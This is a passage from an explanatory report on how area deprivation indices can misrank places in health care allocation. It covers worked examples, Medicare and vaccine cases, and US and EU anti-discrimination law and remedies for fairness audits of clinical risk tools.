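|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 8% | $250,000 | −17,200 | −0.02 |
| South | 30% | $400,000 | −27,520 | 0.12 |

A higher score means a more deprived district. North scores higher with raw values, but South scores higher with standardised values. A hospital that used the raw version to direct extra nurses would send them to North, where the care-management tool already identifies everyone in need.

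### New York and Washington

Researchers noticed the problem because the published rankings looked wrong to people who knew the places. UAlbany's *Study Suggests Common Tool for Measuring Socioeconomic Disparities May be Flawed* (2023) reports that Edward Hannan and colleagues found the Atlas rated parts of New York State as barely deprived despite high poverty and unemployment and low education levels.

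Robst, Cogburn and colleagues (2024), in *The development of the Community Deprivation Index*, built a standardised index for Medicare to use instead of the ADI. The average national percentiles under the two indices were:

| Area | ADI | Community Deprivation Index |
|---|---|---|
| The Bronx | 27 | 77 |
| Brooklyn | 9 | 50 |
| Washington, poorest tenth of block groups | 35 | 90 |
| Washington, richest tenth of block groups | 2.2 | 1.7 |

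The ADI rates the poorest parts of the capital as less deprived than a typical American neighbourhood. The new index also has updated measures and weights, and it adjusts for small samples, so standardisation doesn't explain all of the difference. But standardisation was the larger change, moving 70% of block groups into a different decile. The adjustment for small samples then moved 24%.

In 43 block groups, the score rose by more than 90 points. Their median home values were over $1 million, although only 1.5% of the homes were owner-occupied. The census records values only for owner-occupied homes, so a few expensive apartments had outweighed the circumstances of nearly everyone else.

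An index that reports percentiles only ranks areas against each other, so underrating some places means overrating others. In *Estimation of Mortality via the Neighborhood Atlas and Reproducible Area Deprivation Indices*, Gladish, Phillips and Rehkopf (2026) compared the Neighborhood Atlas with their own corrected version. The two differed by at least 20 percentile points in 26% of block groups. The Atlas tended to overrate deprivation in the rural Midwest, where houses are cheap, and to underrate it in cities.

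### The reply from the index's authors

The Wisconsin team defended the ADI in July 2023, in the Center for Health Disparities Research's *The Area Deprivation Index Is The Most Scientifically Validated Social Exposome Tool*. "Social exposome" is the team's term for the social conditions that affect a person's health. They argued mainly that the ADI had predicted health in many independent studies, and they described the criticism as opinion from people who had offered no well-validated alternative. The same month, they released a version that adjusts for small samples. Petterson found that it changed the percentile of 89% of block groups but did not fix the standardisation problem. As of January 2026, Gladish and colleagues still described the error as uncorrected.

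The reply has some support. Limburg, Rehkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Validating 8 Area-Based Measures of Social Risk for Predicting Health and Mortality*, linked the health records of 2.8 million primary care patients to census data and death records. Nationally, the Atlas ADI and a standardised ADI were among the strongest area-based predictors of high blood pressure, diabetes and kidney disease. Cheap housing and poor health often occur together, so an index of house prices and incomes can predict illness fairly well.

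But a good national average can hide local failures. In small towns and rural areas, the standardised version predicted high blood pressure and the Atlas version did not. Gladish and colleagues similarly found that the corrected index did clearly better at predicting life expectancy only in places where the two versions disagreed by 20 points or more. The choice of index changes who gets help in those places, so they matter more for allocation than the places, home to millions of people, that both versions rank alike.

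Petterson answered the reply by arguing that nearly any reasonable measure of poverty correlates with health, so such studies can't show that the 17 measures are working as intended. That seems right. The critics do have indices of their own. Petterson helped develop the SDI, and Gladish, Phillips and Rehkopf created the corrected ADI. Their interest doesn't affect the arithmetic, which anyone can repeat with public data. Hannan's group was milder and called the faults "not fatal". It also objected that a rise in local house prices doesn't make long-standing residents richer if they can't move, a problem that standardising would not remove.

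### What an area average leaves out

A perfect index would still describe places and not people. Suppose a town of 10,000 has a deprived area that contains a fifth of the population. In that area 30% of people are poor, and elsewhere 10% are:

- Poor people in the deprived area: 2,000 × 0.30 = 600
- Poor people elsewhere: 8,000 × 0.10 = 800
- Share of poor people who live elsewhere: 800 ÷ 1,400 = 57%

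A programme that served only the deprived area would miss most of the town's poor, and 70% of those eligible would not be poor. It would still reach more poor people than choosing at random from the whole town, since about 30 of every 100 people it picked would be poor, compared with 14. Most of the town's poor would live in the deprived area only if the poverty rate there exceeded 40%.

Limburg and colleagues found correlations of only 0.11 to 0.33 between area indices and patients' own education, poverty and occupation. Area indices generally predicted the three chronic illnesses better than the individual measures did, but a patient's own education and household poverty predicted death better.

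The usual defence of area indices is that hospitals lack data on individual patients. ASPE, the policy office of the US health department, described the indices as an interim step while information about patients' own social needs remained scarce. Brown writes in *Assessing area level deprivation as a proxy for individual level social risks* that some health organisations have considered using them to avoid the cost of asking patients. Doing so saves money but disadvantages poor patients with better-off neighbours.

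### Vaccines in Minnesota and California

When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce in early 2021, many US states offered them mainly by age. In *Geographically-targeted COVID-19 vaccination is more equitable and averts more deaths*, Wrigley-Field, Kiang and colleagues (2021) modelled what would have happened if Minnesota and California had also used location. They measured each group's risk by its COVID-19 death rate, calculated from 2020 death certificates, and left out health workers and residents of long-term care homes, who already had priority. In the model, making groups with higher death rates eligible could avert more deaths with the same number of doses.

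Vaccinating everyone aged 75 or over would have prevented up to 65% of deaths among white people in California and Minnesota. The figure for Black people was 40% in California and 33% in Minnesota, because more of those who died were under 75. In California, the same rule would have prevented 65% of deaths in advantaged neighbourhoods and 35% in deprived parts of the big cities.

The researchers then extended eligibility to younger people in deprived areas if their death rate was higher than that of the youngest age group already eligible. This improved the match between eligibility and risk by 3% to 9%. The rule added few people, so the gain was modest, but it would also have used few doses.

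The gain was larger when compared with sharply lowering the age limit for everybody, as several states did. When people aged 70 to 74 were next in line, lowering the limit only in high-risk areas would have reached Californians with an average death rate of 222 per 100,000, while lowering it statewide would have reached people with a rate of 145. In Minnesota the figures were 179 and 95.

Targeting could also backfire. The researchers tested a plan to vaccinate all adults in the 500 California census tracts with the highest COVID-19 death rates, in place of some people aged 65 to 69 elsewhere. The plan would avert 8% fewer deaths if it brought in only younger residents, but 17% more if it also raised uptake by half among the tracts' oldest residents. The benefit so depended on home visits and local clinics as much as on the choice of tracts. The model did not include transmission, so it may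 have understated the value of vaccinating whole neighbourhoods.

Deprivation was used in this work both as a measure of need, because death rates justified each area's priority, and as a lawful substitute for race. Wrigley-Field and colleagues expected a rule based on race to face legal and political obstacles, and thought a geographic one would be easier to defend.

It worked better for the first purpose. In Minnesota, people of colour made up 11% of those eligible when areas were targeted, compared with 8% under the lower age limit for everyone. In California, targeting areas made no meaningful difference to their share. Someone who wanted to protect the racial groups at highest risk could fairly object that location was a weak substitute for race. An opponent of racial preferences could object that choosing areas with race in mind is still a racial preference. The best answer to the second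 objection is that death rates would justify choosing the same areas even if nobody knew the residents' race.

### The Pittsburgh drug lottery

In 2020, doctors and ethicists at the University of Pittsburgh designed a weighted lottery for scarce COVID-19 drugs such as remdesivir. Every eligible patient had some chance of treatment. Patients from areas in the three most deprived ADI deciles had a chance 25% higher than the baseline. Essential workers also had a higher chance, and patients whom doctors expected to die of another illness within a year had a lower one.

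Suppose there are 50 courses of a drug for 100 patients, 20 of them from deprived areas, and ignore the other weights. If p is the general chance, then:

80 × p + 20 × 1.25 × p = 50

This gives a p of 47.6%, and a chance of 59.5% for patients from deprived areas. In an unweighted lottery, everyone would have a 50% chance, so the weighting lowers the chance of each of the other 80 patients by 2.4 percentage points.

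The index was used here to measure disadvantage. The extra weight was meant to offset some of the harm the pandemic had done to poor communities, and the lottery did not use a patient's race. The weight was not based on a claim that the drug worked better in people from those areas. A doctor who thinks a scarce drug should go wherever it will save the most lives could object to the extra weight, although the objection is weaker when nobody knows which patients will benefit most.

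A more practical criticism is that an area's average can misdescribe the people who live there. If 30% of the patients from deprived areas and 10% of the others are poor, a poor patient's average chance is 52.7% and everyone else's is 49.6%. A 25% advantage for patients from deprived areas therefore becomes an advantage of about 6% for poor patients. Because the lottery used the ADI, a poor tenant on a street with expensive houses could easily miss out on the advantage. Still, the lottery made smaller mistakes than a strict cut-off would have, because a patient on the wrong side of the line lost only part of their chance.

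### Medicare payments

Medicare used the ADI to help set payments to accountable care organisations, not to rank patients. These organisations are groups of doctors and hospitals that contract with Medicare and take responsibility for the cost and quality of their patients' care. Under the 2023 rules that Petterson describes, an organisation in the Medicare Shared Savings Program could get larger advance payments if more of its patients had low incomes or lived in a deprived area. A deprived area was one at or above the 85th national percentile of the ADI.

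The cut-off has an empirical origin. Maroko, Doan and colleagues (2016), in *Integrating Social Determinants of Health With Treatment and Prevention*, trace it to a study by Amy Kind, who leads the Wisconsin team, and colleagues. That study found that living in the most deprived 15% of areas was closely associated with Medicare patients returning to hospital. But a national cut-off combined with an index of house prices produced odd results. Petterson calculated the share of block groups that qualified in each place:

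| | Atlas ADI | Standardised ADI |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, DC | 0% | 16.0% |
| California | 1.5% | 16.0% |
| Ohio | 28.7% | 18.3% |
| Kansas | 30% | 13.2% |

A separate Medicare experiment called ACO REACH raised the spending target for organisations with many deprived patients and could slightly lower it for others. It combined the ADI with a measure of patients' own low income, which reduced the effect of the index's errors. Robst and colleagues found about 4,700 block groups that ranked among the least deprived 30% in the country on the ADI but among the most deprived 30% on their own index.

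In both programmes, the index measured disadvantage. Robst and colleagues argue that providers in deprived areas have long been underfunded and need money to expand care. Past spending is a poor guide to what such areas need, for the same reason it was a poor label in the 2019 audit. Critics objected that the money would go to the wrong places, though few rejected the aim of funding deprived areas. Some wanted Medicare to consider the SVI. According to Advisory Board (2023), a spokesperson replied that the agency knew of the concerns and was examining other variables.

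Medicare has since moved away from the ADI. ACO REACH replaced it with a new area measure for 2025, according to AJMC. The experiment is due to end on 31 December 2026. In its payment rule for 2026, Medicare also dropped an adjustment to the Shared Savings Program's quality scores that had used the 85th-percentile cut-off. Gladish and colleagues complain that Medicare's revised index is closed source, so outsiders can't check it as Petterson checked the Atlas.

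### Choosing an index and testing the ranking

No index is best for every purpose. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Linking Health Records to Census Bureau Data Identifies Better Ways to Measure Social Risk* (2026) recommends area measures for finding communities with more chronic disease, and individual data for understanding differences in mortality. A hospital can make the choice in six steps:

1. **Write down what the index is for.** It may stand for medical need, for disadvantage or for racial make-up. An index that is good at one of these may be poor at another, and the hospital will have to defend whichever it chose.
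2. **Read the inputs.** Check whether race is among them, whether the publisher standardised the values, and whether each measure makes sense locally. Having no car is a sign of hardship in the countryside but may mean little next to a subway station.
3. **Match the area size to the addresses on file.** If many patients have only a ZIP code or a post office box, an index for block groups won't work for them.
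4. **Choose the comparison group.** In New York's Hudson Valley, Maroko and colleagues compared areas in the most deprived 15% of the region with the rest. The odds of hospital admission were 1.11 times as high. When they ranked each area only against others within 10 km, the ratio was 1.51.
5. **Check the index against a local outcome,** separately for city and countryside and for each racial group. The outcome should depend as little as possible on access to care.
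6. **Repeat the ranking with at least one other index** and count the patients who gain or lose priority, by race and by district.

A hospital could also build its own index. *Comparison of small-area deprivation measures as predictors of chronic disease burden* (Lòpez-De Fede, Stewart and colleagues, 2016) describes one built for Medicaid patients in South Carolina. It used only schooling, poverty and car ownership, yet it predicted chronic disease better than the four general measures tested. But the researchers chose those inputs because they correlated with recorded diagnoses. Where people rarely see a doctor, that method can favour measures that track access to care and so bring label bias into the index.

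The sixth step often reveals disagreement. Of the block groups above the 85th percentile on Petterson's standardised ADI, only 54% were also above it on the Atlas version, although both use the same 17 measures and weights. Different indices can differ even more in how much deprivation they show. *Area-Level Indices and Health Care Use* found that in Indiana the ADI put 68% of areas in its two most deprived categories, while the SVI put 37% in those categories. The University of Michigan School of Public Health's *How measures of community need misread rural and urban areas* reports that the two indices frequently prioritise different communities.

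If nearly all the same patients keep their priority under a second index, the choice matters little and the hospital can use the simpler one. If many don't, the hospital should check where the indices disagree. A cluster of disagreements in districts with expensive housing and many tenants points to the ADI's known fault, and a standardised version should settle most of those cases. When the reason is unclear, staff can ask the affected patients about income, housing and transport. This takes far fewer interviews than asking everyone, because patients on whom the indices agree can keep their current priority.

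## What the law requires of an audit

As of December 2026, neither US federal civil rights law nor the EU's AI Act sets a numerical limit on differences between racial groups in health care. The four-fifths rule was written for employment. In the United States, a hospital's liability depends mainly on whether it meant to treat the groups differently and whether it made reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination. Whether unequal results alone can be unlawful is now in dispute.

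### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means deliberately treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate-impact claims in 1971, in the employment case Griggs v. Duke Power Co., and Congress wrote them into employment law in 1991. According to CHLPI (2025), a health law centre at Harvard, plaintiffs in health care have brought such claims mainly under disability law. More recently, they have also used Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes.

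Either kind of discrimination can involve location. If a manager in the invented town left South out of the programme because most of group B lives there, that would be disparate treatment, even though the tool never receives anyone's group. If the developer added district as an input only because it improved predictions, the 31-point recall gap would be unintended, and a patient would have to argue disparate impact.

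La Cava and colleagues describe proxy discrimination as a form of disparate impact. They draw on the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, who treat redlining as the standard example because it let lenders discriminate covertly. Prince and Schwarcz hold that proxy discrimination doesn't require intent. A feature only has to be useful to the model partly because it disadvantages a protected group.

In Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979), the Supreme Court held that a decision-maker discriminates on purpose only by acting at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. A hospital that keeps a tool after an audit reveals a gap has therefore not automatically committed disparate treatment, because it can know about the gap without intending it.

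### The rule on patient care decision support tools

The most specific US rule is section 92.210 of the regulations that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued under Section 1557 in May 2024. It applies to "covered entities", which include hospitals, doctors and insurers that receive federal money from HHS. Any provider or supplier that receives Medicare payments is covered, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). A covered entity that uses a tool must comply with the rule even if another company developed the tool.

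A "patient care decision support tool" is anything a covered entity uses to support clinical decisions, whether or not it is automated. HHS's letter explaining the rule, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), lists risk prediction and resource allocation among the uses it covers. One of the letter's examples is a flowchart for emergency triage during a crisis, which may discriminate if it screens out disabled patients by their expected response to lifesaving care without assessing each patient's health. The rule therefore covers both emergency triage software and care-management scores.

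Section 92.210 has three paragraphs:

- **(a)** A covered entity must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of these tools.
- **(b)** It has an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of those characteristics.
- **(c)** For each tool identified under (b), it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from using the tool.

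Paragraph (a) took effect on 5 July 2024, and paragraphs (b) and (c) on 1 May 2025. HHS added (b) and (c) after commenters described how hard it was to tell whether a tool had discriminatory features, according to *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, a summary by the law firm Manatt.

The rule doesn't prescribe particular steps. The letter suggests that hospitals identify risky tools by reading published research, keeping a register of their AI tools and asking vendors for the list of inputs. It suggests that they reduce the risk through written policies, staff who can overrule the tool, and audits of how the tool performs in practice. It doesn't specify a measure that an audit must calculate or a gap that a tool must stay below.

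HHS decides case by case whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable. It may consider the hospital's size, what was known about the tool at the time, what the developer disclosed, whether staff used the tool as intended and whether the hospital has a process for evaluating such tools. A large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer would have to do more than a small clinic. The large hospital would also struggle to claim ignorance about a score that predicts spending, since researchers published the best-known audit of one in 2019.

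The letter's main example of a race input is an older equation for estimating kidney function. Staff entered whether the patient was Black, and the adjusted result led to Black patients getting fewer referrals to kidney specialists and fewer places on transplant lists. A hospital could reduce the risk by switching to the newer equation, which leaves out race.

The letter also suggests testing whether a tool's output changes with its measurement of race or another protected characteristic. For race, this resembles the swap test that the town's tool passes despite its failures in South.

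### Tools that never receive race

Paragraph (b) does not list ZIP codes. La Cava and colleagues argue that a duty triggered by a tool's inputs therefore misses much of the problem. Many of the best-known biased tools did not use race. The care-management score that Obermeyer and colleagues audited excluded it, and chest X-ray models have performed worse for underserved groups without receiving any protected characteristic. A hospital that audited only tools with protected inputs could overlook tools like these.

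Second, they argue that the duty may discourage useful tools. Monitoring costs money, so a hospital may prefer software without protected inputs even if it predicts less accurately or produces less equal results. Sometimes including a protected characteristic is the best way to reduce errors. In their simulation, two groups have the same clinical risk factor, but the outcome occurs in 20% of one group and 50% of the other. A model that uses only the risk factor gives both groups the same estimates, so the estimates must be wrong for at least one group. Adding group membership improves the predictions but triggers the duty.

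The first argument is sound for race, but paragraph (b) of the rule also covers age and sex, which nearly every medical risk score uses. The score in the 2019 audit used both, so a hospital would have to identify it today. *45 CFR 92.210* (2024) then requires the hospital to address "the risk of discrimination resulting from the tool's use". Those words are not limited to the characteristic that triggered the duty, so a tool identified because of age might also need a check for racial bias.

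HHS might read the duty more narrowly. In its letter, HHS says that mitigation may vary with the input, and that age may not require extensive efforts because it often has a sound clinical purpose. But one of its examples supports the broader reading. Pulse oximeters measure light passing through the skin and take no race input, yet HHS says hospitals may need to reduce the risk from them because they can overestimate blood oxygen in patients of colour.

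Paragraph (b) doesn't specify whose race an input has to measure, so it is unclear whether the paragraph covers tools that use the Social Vulnerability Index, which includes the minority share of a patient's neighbourhood but not the patient's own race. A cautious hospital would treat such a tool as covered. The Area Deprivation Index has no minority-share component, so it would not trigger the duty by itself.

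Some commenters asked HHS to address proxy discrimination explicitly in the rule. La Cava and colleagues report that HHS chose instead to evaluate such claims case by case. That choice is defensible because the same address can point to infected ticks in one tool and to missed appointments in another. A general ban on ZIP codes would remove both uses, and a duty to review every feature correlated with race would cover almost every feature. But a hospital can't know in advance which uses HHS will accept, and HHS may never examine a tool that nobody complains about.

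La Cava and colleagues propose that hospitals start instead with tools that affect outcomes where researchers have already documented differences between groups, whatever inputs the tools use. This would have put the 2019 score near the top of the list. They concede that someone would first have to define a "known" disparity. They also want a standard implementation guide, partly because a hospital can't equalise every error rate when groups have different rates of need. Without guidance on which errors count as discrimination, a developer may fear that any design could break the rule.

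HHS assumed that an organisation could review all its tools in one hour. A review of a single kidney-function equation with two variables took ten months. Most reviews would be shorter, since that one had to settle a national scientific dispute, but an hour would barely be enough to collect the vendors' input lists.

### The end of disparate-impact liability under Title VI

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. From December 1964, federal regulations under Title VI also banned running such a programme in ways that had a discriminatory effect. A patient in South could have complained to HHS under those regulations without accusing anyone of racism.

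On 23 July 2026, HHS announced a final rule that ended this liability at once. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, HHS issued the rule without first inviting public comment. It removed provisions that:

- banned criteria and methods with a discriminatory effect
- required organisations that had discriminated in the past to take affirmative action to overcome the effects
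- allowed special consideration of race to extend a programme's benefits to groups it was not serving adequately

The third deletion affects remedies. A hospital that wants to reserve places for an underserved racial group can no longer cite the deleted permission, and could face a complaint of disparate treatment if it reserves them.

HHS said the old provisions went beyond the statute and encouraged organisations to balance their results by race. Paula Stannard, director of its Office for Civil Rights, said HHS would not pressure hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". This repeats the quota objection, although the old Title VI wording, unlike the four-fifths rule, set no ratio.

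The Justice Department had made the legal case in December 2025, when it changed its own regulations in Federal Register's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025). Its argument runs as follows:

1. In 1978, the Supreme Court held that Title VI bans only racial classifications that would violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection if a government made them.
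2. The Court had already held in 1976 that unequal effects alone don't violate that guarantee. Someone must prove intent.
3. Title VI therefore bans only intentional discrimination, as the Court confirmed in Alexander v. Sandoval in 2001.
4. Congress authorised agencies to issue regulations that "effectuate" Title VI. A ban on unintended effects forbids conduct that the statute permits, so it does not effectuate the statute.

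The fourth step is the weakest. An agency can sometimes ban more than a statute does to prevent violations that are hard to prove, and intent is hard to prove. The Justice Department replied that the effects rules were far too broad to count as a preventive measure. In Sandoval, the Court noted "considerable tension" between the rules and its precedents but assumed the rules were valid without deciding the question.

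Rosenbaum (2026), a professor of health law, called the Justice Department's account a misrepresentation. Title VI bans "discrimination" and doesn't mention intent. Officials who wrote regulations within months of its passage understood the word to include effects, and Rosenbaum argues that neutral choices about how to run a programme can exclude people as surely as deliberate ones. This history strongly supports the validity of the old regulations, but it helps less with the meaning of the statute itself, because the Supreme Court has rejected Rosenbaum's reading.

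The National Health Law Program's *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* objects that communities have lost a way to challenge barriers that look neutral on paper. The loss is greater because *Sandoval* held that private individuals can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI. Only the government could enforce the disparate-impact rules, and HHS has now stopped enforcing them.

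### Statistical gaps as evidence of intent

HHS will still consider statistical disparities, together with other evidence, when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional, so a fairness audit keeps some legal relevance under Title VI. But a large disparity can no longer support a finding of unlawful impact, as it could before July 2026.

The other evidence, which the Supreme Court described in Village of Arlington Heights in 1977, includes the history of a decision, the events that led to it, departures from normal procedure, and what decision-makers said at the time. If the town's records showed that the developer tested the district for accuracy, that nobody discussed group B, and that recall was the same for both groups within each district, all of this would count against a finding of intent. An email proposing to use the district because it would "keep the numbers down" in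 group B would count heavily in favor of one, even if the gap were much smaller than 31 points.

Under section 92.210, a hospital that finds a gap and records its reasons for keeping or changing the tool is probably in a better position than one that never audited. Ignorance is a poor defence because HHS may ask whether the hospital had a process for evaluating its tools. Hospitals may still have a reason not to audit, since an audit creates a record of what they knew.

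### How the two US rules fit together

Section 92.210 survived the main court challenge to the 2024 regulations. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down several provisions to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS listed these provisions in a June 2026 Federal Register notice. Section 92.210 is not among them, and the notice confirms that the rest of the regulations remain in force. LeadingAge says the July change is limited to Title VI.

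It is still unclear whether a racial disparate-impact claim can succeed under Section 1557. The statute bans discrimination in health programmes "on the ground prohibited under" Title VI and three other civil rights laws, and uses their enforcement mechanisms. If "ground" means only race, Section 1557 can have its own definition of discrimination, and Rosenbaum considers disparate impact a core feature of it. If the statute also adopts Title VI's limits, a race claim requires proof of intent. Federal district courts had already disagreed on this in 2015. In Rumble v. Fairview Health Services, the court favoured a single standard for all Section 1557 claims. In SEPTA v. Gilead Sciences, the court applied the standards of the older laws and rejected a racial disparate-impact claim.

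The regulations don't settle the matter either. Under Section 92.101, recipients of federal money must follow the specific prohibitions in HHS's Title VI regulations, which no longer mention effects. But those prohibitions don't limit the section's general ban on discrimination.

| Racial discrimination claim | Intentional | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| HHS under Title VI | Yes | No, since July 2026 |
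| Private lawsuit under Title VI | Yes | No, since 2001 |
| HHS under Section 1557 | Yes | Unsettled |
| Private lawsuit under Section 1557 | Yes | Unsettled |

Section 92.210 can be used to argue either side of whether discrimination requires intent. A duty to look for the risk of discrimination in software seems to imply that discrimination can happen without intent, because a hospital would rarely need to search its tools to learn its own motives. The other side can reply that the duty concerns inputs such as race in the kidney equation, and that a hospital that applies a different formula to Black patients is treating them differently on purpose.

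Enforcement may matter more than the rule's wording. La Cava and colleagues expected HHS to need public notice and comment to repeal section 92.210, a process that took nearly two years when HHS created the regulations. But they note that a new administration can change its interpretation and enforcement priorities without repealing anything. The letter explaining the rule is dated 10 January 2025, ten days before the administration changed. HHS still uses Section 1557 in race cases. In September 2026, it announced that Duke's medical school admissions had violated both Section 1557 and Title VI (HHS, 2026). Private plaintiffs can also sue under Section 1557, though few have tested it against clinical software.

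### State law

State law may fill part of the gap. The Education Department has made a parallel change to its Title VI regulations, and Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education ends disparate-impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026) advises universities that a legal challenge is likely and that state civil rights laws still apply. State laws still apply to hospitals too. For example, the Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 forbids state and local government bodies from using methods that have the effect of discriminating by race, in nearly the same words that HHS has deleted, and it lets people sue. A county hospital in Illinois could therefore face a disparate-impact claim over a triage tool even if the same claim would fail under Title VI. The Act does not cover private hospitals, so an auditor has to check who owns a hospital as well as which state it is in.

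### Emergency triage in the EU

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their use. Annex III lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems as high-risk, whatever their inputs, so a vendor could not avoid the Act's duties by removing race or postcode. A care-management score is not emergency triage, but it can count as high-risk if a public authority uses it to decide who is eligible for essential healthcare services.

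Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, provide for human oversight and examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Under Article 10, the data must also reflect the geographical setting in which people will use the system, as far as the system's purpose requires. A tool trained on data from North and sold to a clinic in South might not meet this requirement. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no maximum gap between groups.

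These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Triage software can also be a medical device, so a vendor may have to work out which date applies.

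The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, which member states implement through national law, covers healthcare and already bans unjustified disparate impact, which it calls indirect discrimination. A neutral practice breaks the ban if it puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. The directive sets no ratio for measuring that disadvantage. A hospital that used postcodes in triage would have to show that they served a medical purpose and that a less harmful input, such as a direct question to the patient, would not have been enough.

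## Changing the tool and replacing the fixed limit

Neither US nor EU law prescribes a remedy, so a hospital that has traced a racial gap to location has to choose one. The developer can drop location, change the label, replace area data with data about each patient, set separate cut-offs by district, or retrain the tool under a fairness constraint. With a fixed number of places, any remedy that helps some patients takes places from others.

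### Dropping location

The invented town's tool selects severely ill patients everywhere but moderately ill patients only in North. Suppose the developer removes district from the inputs, and the new model relies on last year's spending instead. It still selects the severely ill, but selects the moderately ill only if they spent more than $8,000. In North, 90% of moderately ill patients did, but in South, where clinics are scarce, only 20% did, although they are just as ill.

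- Recall in North: 50% + (50% × 90%) = 95%
- Recall in South: 50% + (50% × 20%) = 60%
- Recall in group A: (0.875 × 95%) + (0.125 × 60%) = 90.6%
- Recall in group B: (0.25 × 95%) + (0.75 × 60%) = 68.8%

The gap falls from 31 points to 22. Most of it remains because past spending contains much of the same information as the district. The model would probably predict future spending almost as well as before, so the developer might wrongly conclude that location had never mattered.

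The developer could remove past spending too. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues advise particular caution with inputs that aren't directly connected to the risk, because these often do little to help predict true need and may widen disparities.

But removing an input can also harm the patients it was supposed to protect. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) tested this for race in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*. They used records of 4,230 people who had surgery for colorectal cancer at Kaiser Permanente in Southern California to predict whether the cancer would return within three years. The table compares models without and with race at a cut-off of 5% risk. A false alarm is a patient above the cut-off whose cancer did not return.

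| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer returned | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Recurrences missed, without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed, with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False alarms, without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False alarms, with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |

Without race, the model missed almost four times as large a share of recurrences in Hispanic patients as in white patients. It was also poorly calibrated for Black patients, overestimating low risks and underestimating high ones. Adding race largely corrected that.

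But adding race did not reduce missed recurrences overall. The share missed was 7.2% without race and 7.3% with it. The percentages imply about ten more missed recurrences among white patients and about ten fewer among the other groups combined, including three or four fewer among Hispanic patients. Khor and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which weighs the recurrences a model catches against its false alarms. Including race raised net benefit for Hispanic and Asian patients but lowered it for white and Black patients. For Hispanic patients, closely monitoring everyone did better than using either model.

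This is fairly weak evidence for keeping race in the model, but it is a good reason to measure every group again after removing an input such as race or location.

### Changing the label

A better label helps when the old one understates need in some groups. In the 2019 audit, a new label removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores. If the town had a label that captured everyone in need, it could allocate its 950 places by need, and recall would be 85% in both districts. Compared with the original tool, 118 people in South would gain a place and 118 in North would lose one.

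Collecting a better label for everyone is expensive, but a developer can first compare labels on a small sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a measure for doing this, called AEquity. The researchers tested it on 1,024 patients from the 2019 audit's public data, about 3% of the total, with equal numbers of Black and white patients. They compared total cost, avoidable cost and active chronic conditions as labels, and report that a sample of this size is enough to find the least biased one. AEquity can only choose among the labels it is given, so if all of them omit people who never saw a doctor, the hospital needs new data.

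### Replacing area data with individual data

Area data can be old as well as imprecise. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the largest suppliers of electronic health records in the UK hold an area deprivation score that was last updated in 2011. The QRISK heart-risk tool still used that score in its 2024 update. An area score can also be wrong for an individual patient, a problem that *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* calls the ecological fallacy.

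A hospital can avoid both problems by asking patients about their income, housing and transport, but it will get fewer answers from people who rarely visit. Suppose the town's new tool finds every severely ill patient, and every moderately ill patient who has answered these questions. If 90% of patients in North and 60% in South have answered, recall is 95% in North and 80% in South. The gap between the groups falls to 9 points, all of it due to unanswered questions. The tool would also select 1,013 people, so the town would need more places.

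A tool that treats a blank answer as "no hardship" will repeat the pattern in the childhood asthma study, where poorer families had less complete records. It would be safer to use the area score when an answer is missing and prompt a nurse to ask.

### Separate cut-offs by district

Many hospitals buy a model they can't retrain. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* suggests adjusting the cut-offs in that case, and recommends changes to the training data or method for organisations that can retrain.

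In the town, a lower cut-off for South could work very well or very badly. If the tool ranks South's moderately ill patients above its healthy ones, the town can lower South's cut-off and raise North's until recall is 85% in both. This moves the same 118 places as a perfect label would.

But if the tool has no information that separates South's moderately ill patients from its healthy ones, extra places would go mostly to people who don't need the programme. Of the 2,330 people it doesn't select there, 170 (7.3%) are in need, so the town would need about 1,600 extra places to find 118 of them (118 ÷ 0.073). A lower cut-off corrects scores that are all too low by a similar amount, but it can't replace missing records.

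District cut-offs also don't help when a tool fails group B equally in both districts. Cut-offs by race would address that gap directly, but could expose a US hospital to a claim of disparate treatment.

### Training under a fairness constraint

A developer can also build the fairness goal into training. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) tested this in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* on payments to Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that Medicare pays according to each member's predicted spending. They used records of 4.4 million people in traditional Medicare, with race partly estimated by an algorithm.

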